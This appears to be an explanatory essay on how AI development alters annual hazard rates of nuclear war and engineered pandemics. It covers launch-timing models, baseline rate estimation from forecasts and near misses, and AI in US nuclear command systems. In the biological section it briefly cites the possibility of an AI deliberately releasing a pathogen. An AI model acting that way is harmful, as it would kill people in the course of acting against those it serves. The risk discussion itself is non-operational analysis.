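# How AI development changes the annual hazard rates of nuclear and biological catastrophe

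## What it means to hold the background hazard constant

Transformative AI is AI that would change civilisation at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people want to delay it so that researchers have longer to make it safe. But nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers would remain during the delay, and a safe and sufficiently powerful AI might end them. Several writers have built small mathematical models of this trade-off. These models usually represent the other dangers as a single fixed annual probability that applies until the AI arrives and then drops to zero or close to it.

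That number estimates how much other risk the world runs if it delays AI by a year, but it leaves out AI's own effect on that risk. The models concern the AI transition, the point at which AI is powerful enough to end or transform the other risks. Governments, laboratories and private individuals already have AI from before that point, or pre-transition AI. A year of delay carries more risk than the fixed number implies if pre-transition AI makes a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely, and less if it makes them less likely.

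### Hazard rates and routes

The hazard rate, $h(t)$, is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting from now to time $t$ without the event is the survival probability:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral is the area under the hazard rate curve. If the rate is constant, the formula becomes $S(t) = e^{-ht}$, so a rate of 0.1% a year gives a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years and a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every ten years, the 50-year chance falls to 64%.

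Two hazard curves with very different shapes can have the same area under them, and so give the same probability of surviving to the end of the period. An estimate of the form "x% by 2100" is therefore not enough to calculate the risk incurred during one year of delay, which depends on the hazard rate in that particular year. When the annual rate is small, it almost equals the probability of catastrophe in that year.

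The total rate is a sum over routes. A route is one distinct way a catastrophe can come about, such as a false missile warning or an attack by a lone actor. Write $b_i$ for a route's baseline rate, the hazard rate that would hold if AI had no effect on the risk, and $k_i$ for its multiplier, the number by which AI raises (above 1) or lowers (below 1) that baseline. Then

$$h(t) = \sum_i b_i(t)\,k_i(t)$$

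Suppose two routes to catastrophe each have a baseline rate of 0.05% a year, and AI triples one and halves the other. The total rises from 0.1% to 0.175% a year. Adding the rates only makes sense if they share a severity threshold, the number of deaths at which an event counts. A rate for wars that kill ten million people can't be meaningfully added to a rate for pandemics that kill everyone. Holding the background hazard constant means fixing every baseline rate $b_i$ and setting every AI multiplier $k_i$ to 1.

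Some of the nuclear multipliers concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to warn of attack and order nuclear use. Others concern second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. AI may also affect crisis instability, in which states in a crisis gain, or believe they gain, from striking first. The main biological quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, matter because developers cannot recall them after release.

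### State risk and transition risk

The timing models distinguish the danger of waiting from the danger of launching. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk, or step risk, comes once, from a change such as launching a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people at nearly everything). Delaying the change does not in itself increase this risk. In the survival formula, state risk is the area under the hazard curve, and a transition with risk $r$ multiplies the probability of survival by $(1 - r)$ once.

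Sorting real dangers into these two categories is harder than it looks, and the sorting affects the answer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics as state risks, along with natural hazards such as asteroids, and puts the total at about 0.003% a year. It compares this with a guess that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point of AI risk, which assumes a starting risk of 50% and roughly fifty years of steady work. On these figures, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and if state risk were the only reason not to delay, the world could wait a thousand years.

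The 0.003% excludes engineered pandemics because the same analysis classifies them as a step risk, one that comes with a new technology. But the ability to engineer a pathogen persists, and once many people have it, each further year is another chance that one of them uses it, as with a state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites a figure from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* of 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.034% a year, roughly ten times the state-risk total. On these numbers, delaying AI still removes more risk than it adds, though by a ratio of less than thirty to one. The analysis acknowledges that speeding AI up could reduce total risk if the dangers from other new technologies turn out to be larger than the danger from AI, or are growing.

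### Binder's launch rule

In 2021 Binder published a model that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as a minimalist trade between accumulated state risk and one-off transition risk. Humanity can build a superintelligent system whenever it likes. If the system is safe, the background dangers end for good. If it is unsafe, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to maximise the chance of the good ending, so the model ignores how well people live while they wait. The derivation is short:

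1. Without a launch, survival falls at the background rate $d$. That is, $dS/dt = -dS$ on the right-hand side with $d$ as the rate, which gives $S(t) = e^{-dt}$ when the rate is constant.
2. A launch at time $t$ fails with probability $r(t)$, so the chance of the good ending is $P(t) = S(t)(1 - r(t))$.
3. The slope of this quantity is $P'(t) = S(t)\,[-r'(t) - d(1 - r(t))]$. The term $-r'(t)$ is the launch risk that a little more safety work removes. The term $d(1 - r(t))$ is the chance of success that the background dangers destroy in the same interval.
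4. Suppose safety work cuts launch risk by a constant proportion $L$ per year, so that $r' = -Lr$. The two terms balance when $Lr = d(1 - r)$, which gives

$$r^* = \frac{d}{L + d}$$

While launch risk is above $r^*$, humanity should wait. Once it has fallen to $r^*$, humanity should launch.

With a background rate of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, $r^*$, the launch risk below which waiting no longer helps, is about 1%. At a launch risk of 5%, waiting another year removes about 0.5 percentage points of that risk and adds a little under 0.1 points of background risk, so the total falls. At a launch risk of 0.5%, waiting removes only 0.05 points and adds 0.1, so the total rises.

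The rule is sensitive to the background rate $d$. If launch risk starts at 50%, it takes 39 years to fall to a threshold of 1%. If $d$ is 1%, the threshold is 9% and the wait is 17 years. A government that fears its own destruction more than human extinction might well use the higher rate, and it would then accept a launch about nine times as dangerous.

If $d$ is constant and above zero, the probability of surviving without superintelligence tends to zero over time, so even a very dangerous launch beats waiting forever if it has some chance of success. If the rate instead fell fast enough for the total area under its curve to be finite, humanity would have some chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence, and never launching could be the best policy.

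Binder's 0.1% is an illustration, whereas Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, took its number from a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, of which 5 points came from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's post *Differential technological development* spreads the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100, or 0.16 points a year, and treats these other risks as negligible once safe AI exists. On these assumptions, developing AI five years sooner avoids about 0.8 points of other risk. The haste would cancel that gain if it raised the risk from AI by about a sixth, from 5% to 5.8%. The post expresses little confidence in the survey's estimates.

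### Bostrom's version: everyone's own mortality

Bostrom's 2026 paper has the same structure but a much larger background rate. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and most of them are threatened by old age and disease. Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, so the background rate $m_0$ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, medicine lowers the rate to $m_1 = 1/1400$, about the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today.

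If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk $x$ raises life expectancy when $(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$, which means $x$ is below 97%. When readers focused on that figure in the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that it was meant to show only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable.

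The timing model adds safety progress. Launch risk starts at $p_0$ and decays at the rate $L$, and expected remaining life from a launch at time $t$ is

$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-Lt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. $E(t)$ is highest when the launch happens once the risk has fallen to $(m_0 - m_1)/(m_0 + L)$. This is Binder's rule with a small correction for the mortality that remains after the launch. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%, compared with Binder's 1%. An initial risk of 20% then justifies waiting eight months, and an initial risk of 50% justifies waiting 9.4 years.

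| Model | What the background counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | Existential catastrophe from nature, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.003% |
| Binder | Human extinction from causes other than superintelligence | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Open Philanthropy | Human extinction from causes other than advanced AI | 0.16 points |
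| Bostrom | Death of an average living person from any cause | 2.5% |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 800, mostly because of what each rate includes. What is included also changes how much AI's effect on nuclear and biological risk can matter. Adding another 0.1% a year to Bostrom's background rate moves the launch threshold from 18.6% to 19.2%, while adding the same amount to Binder's doubles the threshold.

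Few people hold either view in its pure form. One reader recoded Bostrom's model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, and the eight-month wait became eleven years. Bostrom added in the same discussion that a big nuclear war, a bad engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order would be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. Counting such events means using a lower severity threshold than Binder's, which should give a higher rate.

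### What happens if mortality shifts near AGI

Bostrom relaxes the constant rate only in a passage on shifting mortality rates, where he lets $m_0$ jump to a new value when the second of the paper's two phases begins. The first phase lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks) is ready to deploy. In the second, developers deliberately hold it back.

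The jump could be up or down. Specialised AI systems might spread the ability to make bioweapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air, destabilise politics, or raise the stakes between states enough to trigger a major war. They might also produce medical breakthroughs, but new treatments would take years to get through clinical trials and reach billions of people. Bostrom concludes that a dramatic change in global mortality around that time "seems likelier to be for the worse than for the better", and counts this as a reason to keep any pause short.

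The best pause lengths under different mortality rates appear below, assuming that AGI is available immediately and that safety progress is fast at first and then slows. The calculations discount the future at 3% a year and treat life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now.

| Initial launch risk | Mortality falls to 1/1,400 | Mortality stays at 1/40 | Mortality doubles to 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
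| 5% | 4.9 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 18.0 years | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 24.7 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

Bostrom calls the effect of the doubling fairly modest, but the doubling itself would require an enormous increase in catastrophe risk. It means an extra 2.5% chance of death per person per year, so AI would have to multiply a 0.1% annual catastrophe rate by about 26.

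The argument that change would be for the worse also rests only on how far total mortality could rise or fall. Most people die of age-related and other medical conditions, so only medicine could lower the total quickly. War and engineered pandemics contribute little to it in an ordinary year, so abolishing them would barely lower it, while a severe war or pandemic could raise it a great deal. All of this could be true even if AI halved the hazard rates of nuclear and biological catastrophe. The passage doesn't estimate the multipliers for those two dangers, which could be above or below 1.

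A reader made a related complaint in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: Bostrom works out what follows if mortality shifts, but doesn't estimate how likely the shift is. The reader was thinking of medicine, and wanted a probability that life extension arrives within 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. The paper gives this possibility a couple of paragraphs and some sensitivity tables, while safety progress gets four subphases, eight scenarios and a model of testing. Another reader answered that the passage already models the case, but it models only the consequences, not the probability. Bostrom replied that he had added some remarks but "nothing numerical". The complaint applies equally to upward shifts in mortality, since the passage mentions bioweapons and major war as examples but gives no rate for either.

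### Three assumptions to test

Holding the background hazard constant means assuming that the rates do not change over time, that they are independent of each other and of AI, and that they stop applying at the transition.

Open Philanthropy doubted the first of these in its own model. Risks from future technology look small now, will presumably peak later, and may decline again as prevention improves. Suppose all 14 points of non-AI risk in the survey fell between 2040 and 2060. The rate would be 0.7 points a year in that window and zero outside it, so bringing AI forward from 2035 to 2030 would avoid none of the risk. Bostrom's single jump is more realistic than a constant rate, but pre-transition AI is in use long before AGI is ready, so a gradual change that starts earlier seems at least as plausible. If the rate changes over time, the best launch date in a timing model depends on future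 rates as well as the current one.

Binder's rule treats the background rate $d$ and the speed of safety progress $L$ as independent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a reason to doubt this: a war between great powers, or just worse relations between them, would make cooperation on AI harder and intensify technological competition, and so could raise the risk from AI as well.

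The rates may also depend on AI, in which case two delays of the same length can carry different amounts of nuclear and biological risk, depending on what is delayed. If governments halted AI development altogether, the multipliers might stay near their present values, although people would keep finding new uses for existing systems. If developers held back only the final launch while weaker systems kept improving and spreading, the multipliers would keep changing during the extra year. Bostrom lists something close to this among the ways a pause could backfire, since it would prolong exposure to dangerous applications of AI that already exists.

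Binder sets the background rate to zero after the transition, and Open Philanthropy treats it as negligible but concedes that this may be wrong for some risks. Nuclear weapons would keep their destructive potential in a world with advanced AI, though biological weapons might become much less dangerous. If some hazard survives the transition, an earlier launch removes only the difference between the old rate and the new one. Bostrom's formula accounts for this with $m_1$. There may also be no clear date when the rate changes. Bostrom grants that superintelligence could arrive through a long series of advances and deployments, and uses a single launch event to keep the model simple.

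## Setting the annual rates without AI

To set a baseline rate, an analyst has to choose an event, a severity threshold and an estimation method, then convert the result to a yearly rate. Estimates of "the risk of nuclear war" differ more than a thousandfold, and much of the difference comes from the choice of event and threshold.

### The event and the severity threshold

"Nuclear war" can mean one warhead on a battlefield or thousands on cities. Forecasts for several versions of the event in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) show how much the definition matters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade each other before giving their final forecasts.

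The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2030. Their median forecasts were 0.5% for nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and 0.001% for human extinction. So someone who applies Binder's rule, which counts only extinction, needs a nuclear rate about 4,000 times smaller than someone who wants to avoid any attack that kills a thousand people.

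A biological rate also depends on where the pathogen comes from, because AI could make attacks more likely and natural outbreaks easier to contain.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the hazard rate $h$ has been constant, the chance of going 81 years without such use is $e^{-81h}$. This chance falls to 5% when $h$ is about 3.7% a year, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on $h$.

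A best estimate also needs a prior, a view of how likely each rate was before anyone looked at the record. Laplace's rule treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ years without an event, it gives an estimate of $1/(n+2)$, or 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 100%, and gives $0.5/(n+1)$, or 0.6%. Choosing the Jeffreys prior over Laplace's rule halves the estimate, although the choice is a statistical convention unrelated to nuclear weapons.

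The 81 years without a nuclear attack since 1945 rule out high annual rates but are weak evidence for choosing between low ones. The chance of going 81 years without an attack is 44% if the annual rate is 1%, 92% if it is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. Estimates based only on this record also can't separate the risk of small wars from that of large ones. They give the same rate for nuclear attack and human extinction because neither has happened in that period.

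Forecasters also disagree about which years and events to count. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman starts in 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, which raises the estimate from Laplace's rule to 1.4%. In the XPT, some forecasters counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years, while others excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

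### Near misses and fault trees

Hellman argues that years without a catastrophe provide different evidence about the risk, depending on what partial failures occurred. Before its fatal crash in July 2000, the Concorde had had no fatal accidents. But its tyres failed far more often than those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had looked at these partial failures could have seen the danger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the lesser crises of the Cold War might provide similar evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

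Hellman's *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) breaks one path to war into four steps:

1. An event occurs that could start a major crisis over Cuba. Hellman counts three in 50 years, or 6% a year.
2. The event produces a crisis, with a probability of one in three.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis, with a probability of 10% to 50%.
4. The use grows into full-scale war. Hellman's published total implies another 10% to 50%.

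Multiplying these gives the 0.02% to 0.5% a year that Hellman published in 2008. The first two numbers come from history, and the other two are judgements that account for the whole 25-fold range. Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail, but that is correct only if the two judgements aren't too high.

Participants in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Hellman suggests there was about a 25% chance that a Soviet submarine would fire its nuclear torpedo during the crisis, but some accounts hold that the crew never came close. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cite this incident as an example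 of ambiguous evidence. They collected 60 historical incidents and sorted the ways a war could start into 14 scenarios, but declined to give a probability because it would have taken too much guesswork.

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, uses a simpler argument to estimate a rate of about 1% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. A rate of 10% is almost surely too high, since the chance of surviving 60 years would have been less than one in 500. A rate of 0.1% seems too low, since it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. The historical record supports the upper limit, but the lower limit rests on intuition, backed by an informal poll of about 1,000 people. Going 60 years without such a war is about twice as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 1%.

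*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives a more detailed estimate for one route to nuclear war, a US or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to such a launch, and runs it 10,000 times with each uncertain input drawn from a range of values. The median estimate is 0.9% a year and the mean is 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

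There is almost no data on the most important step, whether a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, in 1995, in which a leader considered doing so. For probabilities like this, they used the same uniform prior as Laplace's rule, which gives a one-in-three chance of a launch next time after a single case without one. They warned that some of their inputs were probably too high, and gave more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. Their mean for false alarms alone is twice Hellman's central figure for nuclear war from all causes, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

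### Forecasts and the conversion to a yearly rate

The methods so far give yearly rates directly. Forecasters usually give a probability $P$ over $n$ years, which converts to a yearly rate $r$ by

$$r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}$$

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. In spring 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, equivalent to 0.24% and 0.05% a year over 21 years. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or about 0.05% to 1% a year.

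The conversion assumes that every year is equally dangerous. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, which would make the rate in that month at least 75 times the average. When the rate is uncertain, converting a long-term forecast can also understate the risk in the next year, even if nobody expects the world to become safer. For example, someone who gives even odds to an annual rate of 1% and one of 0.01% should put next year's risk at about 0.5% and the risk over a century at 32%, but the century figure converts to only 0.39% a year.

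| Estimate | Event | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 81 years without use | Any nuclear attack in war | 0.6% (Jeffreys) or 1.2% (Laplace) |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war through a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) |
| XPT, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.05–0.06% (superforecasters), 0.11–0.12% (experts) |
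| Williams and colleagues | Over 10 million deaths | 0.05% (superforecasters), 0.24% (experts) |

The XPT annual rates barely change with the forecast period. Experts gave 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, which all convert to 0.11% or 0.12% a year. The median expert in effect held the hazard constant, as in the timing models.

Forecasters also seem to respond weakly to some severity thresholds. The 2024 question's threshold of ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the XPT question's threshold of a tenth of humanity, so the 2024 question should have produced a clearly higher rate. Superforecasters' rates were about the same on both questions. The two panels may have viewed the world differently, but it would be odd if the 2024 panel had thought it safer by enough to offset the lower threshold.

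Individual forecasts can be much further apart than these medians. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another group gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022.

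Political events could change the baseline substantially even without AI. In the 2024 study, the median expert would roughly triple the forecast if Russia and the United States fought each other before 2030, and slightly more than double it if China invaded Taiwan. The experts gave the invasion a 25% chance.

In *Reflections*, Scouras compares case histories, expert judgement, risk assessment and complex systems theory, and concludes that none is enough alone. For wars that kill more than 10 million people, 0.05% to 0.25% a year is a reasonable working range, because the forecasts behind it at least share a stated threshold. It's still worth testing a timing model at 1% a year, because most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, and estimates based on near misses are higher.

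### Biological rates by route

Natural pandemics have the longest record. XPT teams mostly put the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. COVID-19 did not reach that toll. Estimates of the rate ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, depending on the period and events that teams included. If a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% continued, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%.

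The forecasts were much lower. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports medians of 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biology experts, or about 0.05% and 0.11% a year. Forecasters mostly attributed their low estimates to vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, a disaster on that scale would need a new pathogen. Travel, ageing populations and changes in land use raise the risk.

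Participants forecast the number of laboratory accidents and attacks by 2050. Dividing the expected number by 28 years gives a yearly rate. An outbreak of uncertain origin counts as a fraction of an event, so one with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory adds 0.3 events.

| Route | Deaths | Superforecasters, per year | Experts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Over 1% of humanity | 0.05% | 0.11% |
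| Laboratory escape | Over 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| State attack | Over 1,000 | 3.6% | 5% |
| State attack | Over 100,000 | 0.5% | 0 (median) |
| Attack by a group or individual | Over 1,000 | 3.6% | 7% |
| Attack by a group or individual | Over 100,000 | 0.14% | 0 (median) |
| Any engineered pathogen | Over 1% of humanity | 0.05% | 0.14% |

The rates for biological attacks are well above the historical record. In the twentieth century, only one state biological attack killed more than 1,000 people, Japan's against China, and no group or individual is suspected of killing that many with a biological weapon. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. But many forecasters doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they can't aim.

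The experts' zeros can't serve as baselines, because any multiple of zero is zero and the model would imply that AI could never make a large biological attack more likely. The zeros are also hard to reconcile with the 10.25% chance the experts gave of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The later date explains some of the gap. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts for particular routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

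The rate for engineered pathogens includes attacks and some laboratory escapes, so adding it to the separate rates for those events would count some of them twice. But it is the only estimate of human-caused risk in the table with a threshold near that of the nuclear forecasts. The best available approach is to treat 0.05% to 0.14% as a total and divide it among laboratories, states, and groups or individuals, using the estimates for smaller events as a rough guide. For attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, superforecasters thought states were about four times as likely as other attackers to be responsible.

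### Why experts and superforecasters differ

Some of the gap comes from who took part. The XPT had 14 biology experts, and only seven answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction. In the discussion under the forum version, Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute said these experts were probably more worried than attendees at a typical health security conference, because recruiting went partly through groups concerned with existential risk.

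Experts and superforecasters also disagree more about how bad a disaster would get than about whether one would happen. In the XPT, nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability for a catastrophe by 2100, but seven times their probability for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this is because the groups disagree about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. For engineered pathogens, the experts' probability was about four times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and 100 times for extinction. The choice between the two groups' forecasts therefore matters much more in a model that counts only extinction.

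Near misses are another source of disagreement. One XPT team wrote that people with higher nuclear forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War close calls. General views on deterrence explain less of the disagreement. In the 2024 study, experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in their opinions on deterrence, escalation, disarmament or nuclear energy, yet their median forecasts differed by a factor of five.

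Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's forecast. The third of experts who guessed best had a median forecast of 2%, close to the superforecasters' 1%, while the third who guessed worst had a median of 25%. This may be only weak evidence that the best-informed experts agree with the superforecasters, because people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an extreme forecast would tend to guess badly. On questions about specific events before 2030, the experts who best predicted their colleagues' answers generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe. It seems safer to run a model with both groups' rates than to choose between them.

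### Counting AI twice

The most serious mistake is to take a recent forecast as the baseline and then multiply it by an estimate of AI's effect. This could count AI's effect twice, because forecasters normally give their overall view of the future, which since about 2023 may well include AI.

Participants in the 2024 nuclear study considered a policy under which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and stop using high-risk models in those systems. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster 7%. They could expect a reduction only if their original forecasts included some danger from AI.

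If the policy removed all of AI's effect, the experts' baseline without AI would be 80% of 0.24%, or about 0.19% a year, and their implied multiplier for AI would be 1.25. Applying that multiplier to the experts' 0.24%, which already includes AI's effect, counts that effect twice and gives 0.30%. The real correction could be larger or smaller, because the policy covers only some uses of AI in five countries and AI may reduce risk elsewhere.

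In general, let $f$ be the forecast rate for a route and $k_f$ the multiplier that the forecasters already had in mind. The baseline is then $b = f/k_f$, and the rate under a new multiplier $k$ is

$$h = f\,\frac{k}{k_f}$$

The estimate should change only to the extent that AI's effect differs from what the forecasters assumed. Few surveys ask for $k_f$, so an analyst usually has to guess it or use older data. Even the XPT's forecasts reflect some expectations about AI, though it closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its nuclear forecasters listed the effect of transformative AI among their uncertainties, and any forecast to 2100 covers decades in which the AI transition might happen. The forecasts to 2030 are less affected. A more recent expert baseline of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic also needs to be checked for assumptions about AI.

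### The sum over routes

With AI taken out of the baselines, the sum over routes needs a list of routes for each hazard, much as Baum and colleagues' model needs its list of scenarios. For nuclear war, the routes are a launch on a false warning, escalation in a crisis, and a planned first strike by a state that expects to escape retaliation:

$$h_{\text{nuclear}} = b_{\text{warning}}k_{\text{warning}} + b_{\text{crisis}}k_{\text{crisis}} + b_{\text{strike}}k_{\text{strike}}$$

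For biology they are natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, state programmes, and attacks by groups or individuals:

$$h_{\text{bio}} = b_{\text{natural}}k_{\text{natural}} + b_{\text{lab}}k_{\text{lab}} + b_{\text{state}}k_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{group}}k_{\text{group}}$$

Besides sharing a severity threshold, the routes must not overlap, so that each event counts only once.

The share of the total that comes from each route can matter as much as the total itself. In the 2024 study, the median expert gave a 1.3% chance that a state would use a nuclear weapon by 2030 in the mistaken belief that it was under attack, and a 1% chance of deliberate use. When each chance is weighted by how much the event would raise the forecast of catastrophe, mistaken launches account for about half of the risk from the two causes in the experts' answers and about a twelfth in the superforecasters'. If these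 shares held for the whole hazard and AI doubled the rate of mistaken launches from what the forecasters had assumed, the experts' total would rise from 0.24% to 0.36% a year, and the superforecasters' from 0.048% to 0.052%.

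## Judging the effect on nuclear warning and command systems

AI's effect on the rate of mistaken launches depends on where states put it in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes the basic requirement for the US system as the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. These aims conflict because a warning system tuned never to miss an attack will raise more false alarms.

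### From sensor to launch order in the United States

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out the order) and force management (maintenance, training and supply).

**Situation monitoring.** Infrared satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and software already processes much of their data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that simpler forms of AI already run in early-warning sensors, within a system of over 200 components. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since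 announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts miss.

Planners choose targets partly from satellite images, and a US intelligence agency uses machine learning for a first pass through them because there are too many for people to check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, sees no risky results from this use so far and thinks it may prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI could also draft new attack options during a crisis, but the president would have no more time to compare them.

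The president's main decision-making aid is a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in steps. The first puts the same pages on a tablet. Later steps add links to databases, then information the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, then recommended courses of action with pros and cons. He thinks each step is defensible but probably riskier than the one before. The later steps are full decision support, meaning software that ranks or interprets information for the person who decides.

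In force direction, AI could find working communication routes for a launch order after an attack has destroyed some of them. Long rates this use as fairly low risk. He puts software that retargets missiles in real time at the high-risk end of the scale, even if a human has to authorise each change.

**Force management** is the least controversial use of AI. The US Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles. That data is spread over 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also favours predictive maintenance. Better tracking might prevent errors like the one in 2007, when an American bomber crew flew across the country without knowing they were carrying nuclear missiles.

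US policy bars AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A 2024 law states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use them requires positive human action.

Experts disagree about how quickly this is happening. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported in June that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was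 probably referring to newer and more general systems than the classifiers already in sensors. He expects AI in NC3 within a decade, and warns that AI in ordinary intelligence systems can shape a nuclear decision without the leader knowing.

### China, Russia and other states

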